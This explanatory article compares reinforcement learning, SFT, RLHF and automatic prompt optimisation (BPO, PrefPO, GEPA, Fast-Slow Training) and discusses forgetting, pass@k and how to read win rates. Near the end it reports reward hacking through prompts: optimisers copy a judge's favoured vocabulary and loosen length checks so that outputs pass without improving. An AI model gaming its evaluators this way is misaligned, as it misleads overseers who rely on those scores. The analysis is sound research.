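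The team also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that used wrong answers, taken from another model, behaved like SFT. In the toy experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the responses therefore matters more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning, and a developer who needs SFT can reduce forgetting by training on the model's own correct responses.

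None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat model was also trained on its own responses, but it lost some of its maths skills. If the reward favours long or unusual responses, even the nearest policy with a high reward can be far from the original model. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that putting part of the adaptation into the prompt reduced drift in the weights.

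### Whether training adds abilities

If reinforcement learning mostly makes responses that a model already gives more likely, it may not teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once.

Here are invented figures for a test with two problems:

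| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training makes this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the original solves more problems when it has 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1%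 to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the code results, since a random program hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

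By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's results well above the base model's at every k. The training examples contained solutions that the smaller model was unlikely to generate on its own.

The best-known counterexample from 2025 is ProRL, a long Nvidia training run whose developers argue that enough training does extend what a model can solve. The run lasted over 3,000 steps and covered maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues found that it left 38.4% of the weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for three runs on maths or code alone from the same starting model. ProRL therefore changed more of the weights, but that doesn't prove the model gained a new ability.

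*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning. The paper examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample and all 29 within 64 samples. GSM8K is easy for current models, so these results provide little evidence about the limits on harder problems.

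Under standard training, a model can't learn from problems it never solves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum, a planned progression of training tasks, can overcome it.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. The base model could already get each step right sometimes, but without training it would almost never have produced the full solution.

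The pass@k test can't fully settle whether training gave a model a new ability. If the base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, training didn't create the ability to solve it. But if all 256 attempts fail, the base model's true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A trained model that solves the problem reliably is more useful in practice, whether or not the base model could ever have solved it. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can pick out the correct response.

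### When a prompt may be enough

A model's success rate also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples, so a better prompt might have raised their scores without further training. The finding that short training mostly brings out existing abilities also suggests that prompting could help. If a model can already do a task but usually uses the wrong format or approach, an instruction may correct it.

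Before training a model, developers can check whether prompting alone produces the behaviour they want. They can write several quite different prompts, sample perhaps 50 responses to each, and count how many show the behaviour. Suppose a customer-service model writes a short, warm reply 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 95% of the time with two example replies in the prompt. Changing the weights would then add little, apart from saving the tokens used by the examples.

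If the best prompt gets good replies only 3% of the time, reinforcement learning still has some good replies to reinforce. If hundreds of responses under many prompts include no good ones, SFT on examples from people or a stronger model is a better place to start.

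## Prompting and RLHF compared on human preferences

Developers can count how often a prompt produces a behaviour they can define. When they want responses that people prefer, they need raters to compare pairs, as in RLHF. These comparisons can also test a better prompt against a change to the weights, but few published studies have done this directly, and the main ones used models from 2021 to 2023.

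### Instructions and worked examples

The quickest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. A shop that wants better replies to complaints might add "Apologise for the specific problem and keep the reply under 80 words". This takes minutes to write and test, but the shop has to know what it wants and be able to describe it.

Worked examples take more effort, because someone has to write or choose good replies. They can convey a tone that is hard to describe, but the model may also copy irrelevant details, such as apologizing about a kettle to a customer who bought a lamp. Long prompts also leave less room for other text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which left only about 1,500 tokens of the models' 8,192-token limit for anything else.

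### Criticism and revision

A model can also improve its own drafts. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a response, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Each step had its own prompt with worked examples, and the examples of criticism named a specific fault and a fix. The revision prompt also contained all the earlier drafts and criticisms. Four rounds take nine calls to the model instead of one.

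In one example, a user mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the draft reply is that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The criticism is that the draft contains no information about the game and shows little understanding of the user. The revision mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, then asks whether the user has played before.

For conversation, people compared drafts with revisions without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 served as a second judge. Revisions won by 74.6% to 25.4% when GPT-4 was the writer, and by 59.9% to 40.1% when ChatGPT was. Madaan and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 49.2 and 19.8 points. Each figure is the revisions' share of wins minus the drafts' share, so a 60–40 result appears as a gain of 20 points.

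The extra computation doesn't fully explain the gains, since people still preferred the revision to four separate drafts from ChatGPT. But maths accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. Self-criticism therefore helps most with faults the model can detect in its own work.

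### Rewriting prompts from preference judgements

Preference data can also train a model to write better prompts. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to encourage the qualities of the preferred one. The team then trained Llama-2-7B-chat to turn the original prompts into the rewritten ones. The trained model rewrites each request before a second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers it.

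One original prompt is "Evaluate the following expression: (6+2)*(2-2)." The rewritten prompt makes the same request but adds "and provide a step-by-step explanation of the evaluation process". Anyone can read the change and judge whether it is an improvement.

The rewriter also makes visible mistakes. It turned a request to open a discussion about "a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence. When a user supplied a passage about dolphins and asked for five facts from it, the rewritten prompt left out the passage. It replaced a question about how to hot-wire a car with one about car security, which may be the right policy but is not what the user asked.

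The preference data seem to matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to BPO's prompts won 54% of comparisons with its responses to the original prompts and lost 32%, a margin of 22 points. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the prompts itself, without seeing any preferred or rejected responses, the margin was only 4.6 points.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) searches for a better prompt without training a rewriter. The user supplies a starting prompt and written criteria. In each round, the program takes two prompts from a pool and generates responses with both. A judge model reads the responses but not the prompts, picks a winner and explains its choice. An optimiser model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

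For the shop, the criteria might be that a reply should include an apology and the date the refund will arrive. Suppose the two prompts are "Reply to this customer" and "Reply to this customer and explain our refund policy". If the first prompt produces a reply with no date, that prompt loses, and the optimiser might add "Say when the refund will arrive".

Like RLHF, PrefPO uses comparisons, but GPT-5 supplied the preferences instead of people, and the main tests used tasks with automatic scoring. One test used 148 prompts with precise instructions that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. After PrefPO optimised the prompts, GPT-4o passed all 20 attempts on 82.4% of them. Singhal and colleagues chose the first version of each prompt that passed 20 times in a row, so some versions probably passed by luck. A prompt that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in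 a row.

Prompt optimisation can also produce a counterpart to reward hacking. For example, TextGrad, a rival optimiser to PrefPO, changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. This makes the length check easier to pass, but the user had not asked for an exact length. A judge model flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the optimisers is more reliable than either rate.

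### How to read a win rate

Suppose people compare a prompted model with an RLHF model on 200 requests, and the prompted model wins 112 times, or 56%. The standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200) = 0.035

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from 49% to 63%. Since 50% lies inside it, the test doesn't show that either model is better, but it does make a large advantage for the RLHF model unlikely. If the true win rate is 56%, the evaluators need about 540 comparisons for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes 50%.

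The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Four comparisons from one conversation contain less information than four from different conversations, because a user's tastes and the subject carry over. The real interval is then wider than the one the formula gives.

A win rate can also mislead if it is reported without the share of ties. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares two Instruct models, which could already follow instructions, with versions of them that were trained further. After DPO, the Qwen Instruct model won 214 comparisons with the original, lost 242 and tied 344 (43% of the total). Leaving out the ties gives a win rate of 46.9% with an interval of 42.4% to 51.5%, so there is no clear winner. Counting each tie as half a win gives 48.3%.

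### Length control and blind judging

Prompts that ask for explanations tend to produce longer answers, so a judge's bias toward length can distort these comparisons as well. Researchers can correct for this by fitting a model that predicts the judge's choice from the system and the difference in length, then using it to calculate the win rate for answers of equal length.

Suppose a prompted model's answers are on average 200 tokens longer than the RLHF model's, and every extra 100 tokens adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. If length is the only difference that affects the judge, the prompted model wins σ(0.4), or about 60%, of comparisons at that average difference and 50% at equal length. But correcting for length can understate the prompted model's quality, because some of the extra tokens may contain information the user wanted. Reporting both win rates, along with the average lengths,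 lets readers see how much the correction changes the result.

Correcting for response length can change a win rate by more than the difference between training methods. Yang and colleagues report raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.60% for DPO and 25.15% for their own variant of it, a lead of 0.55 points. Correcting for length raised the variant's score by 1.4 points, to 26.57%.

Evaluators should also judge blind, as in the earlier monitoring example, without seeing the system prompts. Askell and colleagues slowed the faster models so that all responses appeared at the speed of the slowest, since people might otherwise recognise a small model by its speed. For a method such as BPO, evaluators should judge responses against the user's original request, because a response can answer the rewritten prompt well and still miss what the user wanted.

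The result of even a well-designed blind test depends on the judges. In Askell and colleagues' test, contractors preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the models being equally capable. A tie between prompting and RLHF could likewise mean that the judges missed a real difference.

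### Prompted base models

The cleanest evidence about prompting comes from base models, which have had no preference training. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave their 14-conversation prompt to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without tuning it on any test. It contained no examples of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the larger models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt made the smaller models write worse code and the two largest write better code.

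The team also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they called context distillation. The training minimises

KL(π_0(y | prompt) ‖ π_θ(y))

Here π_0 is the original model with the long prompt, and π_θ is the model in training, which doesn't see the prompt. Suppose π_0 begins its answer politely 80% of the time and π_θ does so 20% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, a polite opening or any other, the divergence is 0.83. If training raises π_θ's rate to 70%, the divergence falls to 0.03. The method needs no human comparisons and frees the space that the prompt occupied.

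Context distillation differs from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the prompt's text. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. SFT on that list trains the model to produce a list that starts at 1. Distillation trains the model to behave as it would with the list in its prompt, so the distilled model would start at 64.

Askell and colleagues ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and on questions from the Stack Exchange Q&A websites. They saved the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position and trained models of every size to match those probabilities.

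Contractors then chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest response. The table shows how often they preferred each alternative to the same model with the full prompt.

| Alternative to the full prompt | 13 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | 46% | 46% |
| A prompt with one conversation | 44% | 47% |

The team collected about 6,000 comparisons over 14 pairs of models, about 430 per pair. With 430 comparisons, a result of 46% has an interval of 41% to 51%. The two distillation results together make a small loss likely, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is weak. One conversation did nearly as well as 14, so most of the benefit may come from establishing the format of a helpful dialogue.

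The test left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format, and it did not include an RLHF model. It therefore shows that a prompt and a weight update can have similar effects when the update copies the prompt, but it doesn't show how either compares with training on human preferences.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a prompt containing examples of following instructions, and their labellers preferred InstructGPT. Both systems started from the same kind of base model, so this is a fairer test than adding a prompt to a finished chatbot. But InstructGPT had learned from labellers' example responses as well as their comparisons, so the preference can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Its training prompts also came from the same service as the test prompts, which gave it an advantage over the prompted GPT-3, which had only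 a short list of examples.

In 2023, URIAL revived the case for prompting by giving base models a few fixed examples of good responses. A 2024 reply found that it performed worse than instruction tuning. Instruction tuning can consist of SFT alone, so this result is evidence for changing the weights but doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

### BPO against PPO and DPO

Cheng and colleagues compared prompt rewriting with preference training on Vicuna, an open chat model. They drew the data for BPO and PPO from the same four public datasets. GPT-4 judged responses to 732 questions from four test sets. The figures are average margins, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

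| Comparison | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

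According to the paper's abstract, BPO can outperform both PPO and DPO, but its results against DPO are a tie. The tiny leads also depend on the averages giving every test set equal weight, though the sets range from 80 to 252 questions. Converting the percentages back into counts puts DPO slightly ahead, by 342 wins to 324 with the smaller model and 337 to 330 with the larger one. Both differences are far too small to show a winner.

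BPO's lead over PPO is more substantial, and a second judge, Claude, also favoured BPO over PPO with both models. But PPO improved Vicuna much less than DPO did. The team trained its reward model and ran PPO for one epoch each, using a public toolkit's recommended settings, so a better-tuned PPO run might have closed the gap.

Both judges were language models, and BPO's prompts often ask for more detail. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length but didn't correct the win rates for it. Some of BPO's gains could therefore reflect longer answers.

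The most useful result is that BPO still helped after DPO. An organisation that has trained a model on preferences can improve results further by improving its users' prompts, and training may still help if the prompts have already been improved. However, Vicuna is far behind current models, and a newer model may need less help interpreting a vague request.

### Preference training in the prompted model

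Most tests of prompting use models that have already had preference training. The prompt then gets credit for an ability that depends partly on earlier changes to the weights. Here are invented win rates against a fixed set of reference responses:

| | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 10% | 30% |
| After RLHF | 50% | 60% |

In the RLHF-trained model, the prompt raises the win rate from 50% to 60%, but this doesn't show that prompting can replace RLHF. With the best prompt, the model wins only 30% of comparisons without RLHF and 60% with it. A fair comparison tests the model before and after RLHF, both with and without a prompt. It also needs a separate search for the best prompt before and after training, because a base model and a chat model may respond to different prompts.

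Self-Refine depends on earlier training because, according to Madaan and colleagues, it needs a model that is good at following instructions or learning from examples in the prompt. In their tests, Vicuna-13B often failed to write criticism in the required format. Even when they supplied the criticism, the model repeated its first answer or invented a conversation. The successful tests used models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already been trained with RLHF.

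BPO has the problem in a less obvious form. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate a model trained with RLHF, although they did not train it on preferences directly. ChatGPT also wrote the improved prompts, and the rewriter began as a Llama chat model already trained with RLHF. BPO leaves the answering model unchanged, but it still involves training the rewriter's seven billion weights.

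A company choosing a method today usually starts with a model that has already had preference training, so the confound may not matter much. Its choice is between a better prompt and further training. In the 2026 Qwen comparison, DPO on top of the Instruct model brought no clear improvement over the original. Starting from an SFT version of the same model, DPO won 82.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but SFT alone had won 79.0%, so most of the gain came before the preference training. A fair test would give both candidates their best prompts and include the SFT model. Otherwise, the company may credit preference training with an improvement that came from SFT.

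## Prompt search and reinforcement learning compared on scored tasks

When a program can score the output, researchers can compare prompting with changing the weights without paying people to judge responses. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that automatic prompt search beat reinforcement learning on five of six such tasks, with far fewer rollouts. In May 2026, a team that included GEPA's lead author found that reinforcement learning did better than GEPA's prompt search alone, and alternating the two did better still. The two teams gave reinforcement learning very different amounts of training, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.

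### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts of a system that calls a language model one or more times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the system searches, summarises what it found, writes further search queries and then answers. Each of these calls has its own prompt. One round of GEPA has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate from a pool that at first holds only the starting prompts.
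2. Run it on three training tasks, recording the model's text, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Give this record to a language model and have it rewrite the prompt for one of the calls.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score hasn't risen.
5. Otherwise, score it on every validation task and add it to the pool.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

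The starting prompt for the second HotpotQA search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini includes a note that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, it tells the model to search for the region.

The choice in the first step matters a great deal. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these (invented) validation scores:

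| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best average would pick A every time and might never find what makes B good at task 4. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt dominates it, and picks among them in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. Here it would pick A 75% of the time and B 25%. On four benchmarks, this rule raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average.

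### Written feedback and a single score

GRPO reduces each rollout to one number and compares it with the other numbers in its group. If a HotpotQA system misses a page it needed, the low reward makes everything it wrote in that rollout less likely. GEPA's feedback includes the title of the missing page, so the model that rewrites the prompt can work out why the search failed and write a rule to prevent that failure. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the feedback lists which requirements the response met and which it broke.

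GEPA changes the prompt while GRPO changes the weights, but they also differ in how much they learn from each rollout. If GEPA scores higher, its richer feedback could be the reason, so the result alone does not show that storing a lesson in a prompt works better than storing it in the weights.

Agrawal and colleagues note that people could also supply the feedback. If a grader gave a reply 2 out of 5 and wrote "too cold for someone who has just been bereaved", GEPA would get far more information than a reward model gets from the score alone. The six benchmarks used automatic feedback, so they provide no evidence of how well human feedback would work.

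### The results on Qwen3-8B

The table gives scores on held-out test questions. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | What the system does | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions from several Wikipedia pages | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Finds the pages needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
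| PUPA | Uses an outside model without revealing personal data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves maths problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Solves competition maths problems | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about six points, but over 90% of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 0.7 points. On LiveBench-Math, it is less than one question. GRPO's win on AIME-2025 is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 questions, each attempted five times. GRPO got 57 of the 150 attempts right and GEPA 48. Even if all the attempts were independent, that gap would be only about 1.1 standard errors.

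The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO counts only GEPA's rollouts up to the point where it found its best prompt. On IFBench, that took 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's 24,000. But nobody knows at that point that the search has found its best prompt, and the full run used 3,593. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, which only helps to choose between prompts.

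A variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search did worse on Qwen3-8B, with an average of 52.40. Its IFBench score fell to 28.23, well below the starting prompt's score, so automatic prompt search can also make a system worse.

### Whether the GRPO run was too weak

GRPO's gains were small. After 24,000 rollouts, the trained model answered three more of the 300 HotpotQA questions than the untrained model did, and it did slightly worse on IFBench. With so little improvement, another method's win over GRPO may be due more to the particular training run than to GRPO itself.

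The GRPO runs trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The adapter's small size probably wasn't the main limitation, since Thinking Machines found that small adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning if the learning rate is about ten times higher. Agrawal and colleagues used that ratio, with learning rates of 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for full training. They tried several values of the learning rate, KL coefficient and gradient limit by hand, which is less thorough than a systematic search. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those were full training steps, the 500-step run updated the weights only 25 times.

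The small size of the run is a clearer limitation. The ReFT and R1-Zero runs used millions of rollouts, and Agrawal and colleagues say that recent GRPO projects typically use up to hundreds of thousands. Their comparison is fair for a developer limited to 24,000 rollouts, but it doesn't show where GRPO would have levelled off.

Another possible cause of the IFBench result is that GRPO improved the model on the kinds of requirement it was trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones. The training questions came from a different set, and the test used 58 kinds of requirement that did not appear in training.

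To check whether LoRA had limited GRPO's performance, the team also used GRPO to train all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, in which the model writes a single search query. GEPA's lead was about as large as before. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on HoVer, but the team checked only one task, and a longer or better-tuned GRPO run might have caught up.

### Why prompt search stalls on some tasks

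Prompt search achieves very little on some tasks. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which raised its IFBench score from 35.03% to 39.12% but left its AIME-2025 score at about 47%.

Their explanation is that on some tasks a search can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones, because a prompt's measured accuracy contains random noise, just as a win rate does. If one prompt's true accuracy is 40% and another's is 60%, about 50 responses from each are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. If the true accuracies are 50% and 54%, it takes about 1,250 from each. The differences between prompts were large compared with this noise on IFBench, but smaller than the noise on AIME.

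Adding training questions can make it harder to tell which prompt is better. Suppose prompt A solves one question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Either question alone shows a clear difference between the prompts, but both prompts average 50% across the two. Gao and colleagues found that different AIME questions often favour different prompts, whereas a prompt that helps with one IFBench question tends to help with others.

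The p1 method uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes system prompts, while the model that answers the questions stays frozen. It measures how well each small set of questions distinguishes between candidate prompts, then trains on the set that does so best. Training on all 30 AIME 2024 questions brought no improvement, but training on two of them produced prompts that raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026.

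That gain probably makes the method look better than it is, because the team tried several sets of questions and this pair did best. Another pair reached 50.1% on AIME-2025, and one run on a single question fell to 45.0%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained about two points at best. On IFBench, where prompts that do well on one question tend to do well on the others, training on all 64 questions worked better than training on a subset.

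The successful AIME prompt tells the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts. It contains no mathematics, so it probably brings out an ability the model already had. GEPA's prompt included formulas for one kind of geometry problem, which were of little use on other questions.

### Alternating between prompts and weights

Tiwari and colleagues, whose team includes GEPA's lead author, state that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, optimizes the prompts and updates the weights. The prompts are the "fast" part, because a rewrite takes effect at once, and the weights are the "slow" part.

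Each cycle begins with GEPA, which runs on the current model and returns four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. The next six reinforcement learning updates use these prompts. With eight prompts, the model answers each problem once under each prompt, and the program computes the advantages across all eight responses. GEPA then starts again from the existing prompts, because the model has changed and may need different instructions.

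The table compares the methods on two tasks with Qwen3-8B, in percent. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function will return, and HoVer-hard is a difficult version of HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
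| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Here reinforcement learning beats GEPA by about ten points on both tasks. The CodeIO figure comes from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times the 24,000 used in the GEPA paper's GRPO runs. The tasks and settings also differ, so the extra rollouts may not fully explain the difference in results. But the comparison suggests that 24,000 rollouts are too few to show what reinforcement learning can achieve.

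The fourth row covers mmGRPO, an earlier way of combining the two methods that Ziems, Soylu and colleagues proposed in 2025. It optimises the prompts once and then runs GRPO on the weights. In this test, the optimised prompt helped at the start, but reinforcement learning without it reached the same final performance. Giving GEPA a larger budget before training made no difference. When the order was reversed on HoVer-hard, accuracy was 16.4% after reinforcement learning and rose to 19.3% after GEPA. Fast-Slow Training reached 21.2% under the same conditions.

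GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, rewrote the prompts in these experiments, so Fast-Slow Training had access to outside knowledge that plain reinforcement learning lacked. That knowledge can't easily explain the whole gain, since a prompt written before training brought no lasting benefit, but it makes the method harder to compare with training that uses only a score.

Written feedback helped most where the model almost never succeeded. In one experiment, a smaller Qwen model had to find a path through a graph with 25 branches at the start, only one of which led to the goal. A path with any mistake earned 0. With plain reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, the feedback showed where each path had failed, and the model solved a few problems using the first improved prompts. Reinforcement learning then had some correct answers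 to build on, and the reward began to rise at around step 50.

### Ceilings, drift and later learning

To estimate where each method would level off, Tiwari and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to validation accuracy during training.

| Task | Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning | Fitted ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Maths | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% |

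These ceilings are estimates, and the reinforcement learning ceiling on HoVer-hard is lower than the 19.7% that its best checkpoint reached. The best checkpoints differed by 3.2 points, less than half the 7.7-point gap between the fitted ceilings. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Fast-Slow Training also scored higher in a run with Qwen3-32B, at 22.3% to 21.0% for the best checkpoints.

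At the same reward, the weights trained with Fast-Slow Training had up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model. Less divergence should mean less forgetting, according to the experiments in RL's Razor. The difference did not appear on the maths task, and the researchers attribute this to a starting model that followed instructions poorly.

Fast-Slow Training also produced less drift than reinforcement learning alone when a judge supplied the reward, the case closest to RLHF. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers to medical questions against a rubric written for each question. After 500 steps, OLMo-3-7B scored 77.9% with a divergence of 0.059 under Fast-Slow Training, and 74.6% with a divergence of 0.071 under reinforcement learning alone. The researchers measured both divergences without the learned prompt. Users receive the model and the prompt together, so the responses they see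 may diverge from the original model's by more than 0.059.

Low drift in the weights also has a drawback, because the prompt holds part of what the system has learned. On CodeIO, the Fast-Slow model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% with no learned prompt. Removing or shortening the Fast-Slow model's prompt could lose most of the improvement.

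The team also tested how well trained models could learn a new task, HoVer-hard. After training on maths, the model from plain reinforcement learning failed to learn it, and its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps. The Fast-Slow model learned it almost as well as the original model did. After training on physics, the gap was smaller, with the Fast-Slow model at 24.2% and the plain reinforcement learning model at 19.9%.

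Another run moved from HoVer to CodeIO and then to physics, with 200 steps on each. At the end, the methods had these CodeIO scores:

| Method | CodeIO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With a KL penalty toward the original model | 20.2% |
| With one new GEPA prompt for each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

If drift in the weights had caused the failure, the KL penalty should have helped if it was strong enough. One new prompt per task recovered most of the loss. The main benefit in this run therefore seems to come from adapting the prompt to the new task rather than from keeping the weights close to where they started. When the tasks came in the opposite order, Fast-Slow Training again did much better on CodeIO, but plain reinforcement learning finished ahead on HoVer, 49.0% to 45.6%.

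### Reward hacking through prompts

Prompt search can exploit a faulty scorer just as training can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a September 2026 framework paper by Vansh Wahi, describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised a judge model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt did this by copying vocabulary the judge tended to accept, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

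Both incidents come from Wahi's own earlier work, and neither was a controlled comparison with training. They show that the problem occurs but not how often. Unlike a bad answer to one user, a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later request.

A prompt may raise a model's score while making its responses worse, even though it can't change the model as freely as training can. Wahi illustrates this with a small calculation on five possible responses. The most common one has a probability of 50% and no real value, but the scorer gives it 0.90 out of 1. A limited adjustment, standing in for a prompt, raises its probability to 92%. The average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04.

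In a second version, the scorer overrates only responses that the model rarely gives. The limited adjustment then ends at a true quality of 0.60, while a freer one, which represents training, peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The limits of a prompt help protect against the scorer's mistakes about rare responses but do little against its mistakes about common ones. Real prompts don't follow this formula, so the figures only illustrate the argument.

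Wahi cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning finds more loopholes. In that study, reinforcement learning beat methods that don't change the model's weights. The widely quoted 25-fold gap comes from a single example about social-media engagement, and Wahi warns against treating it as a general rate.

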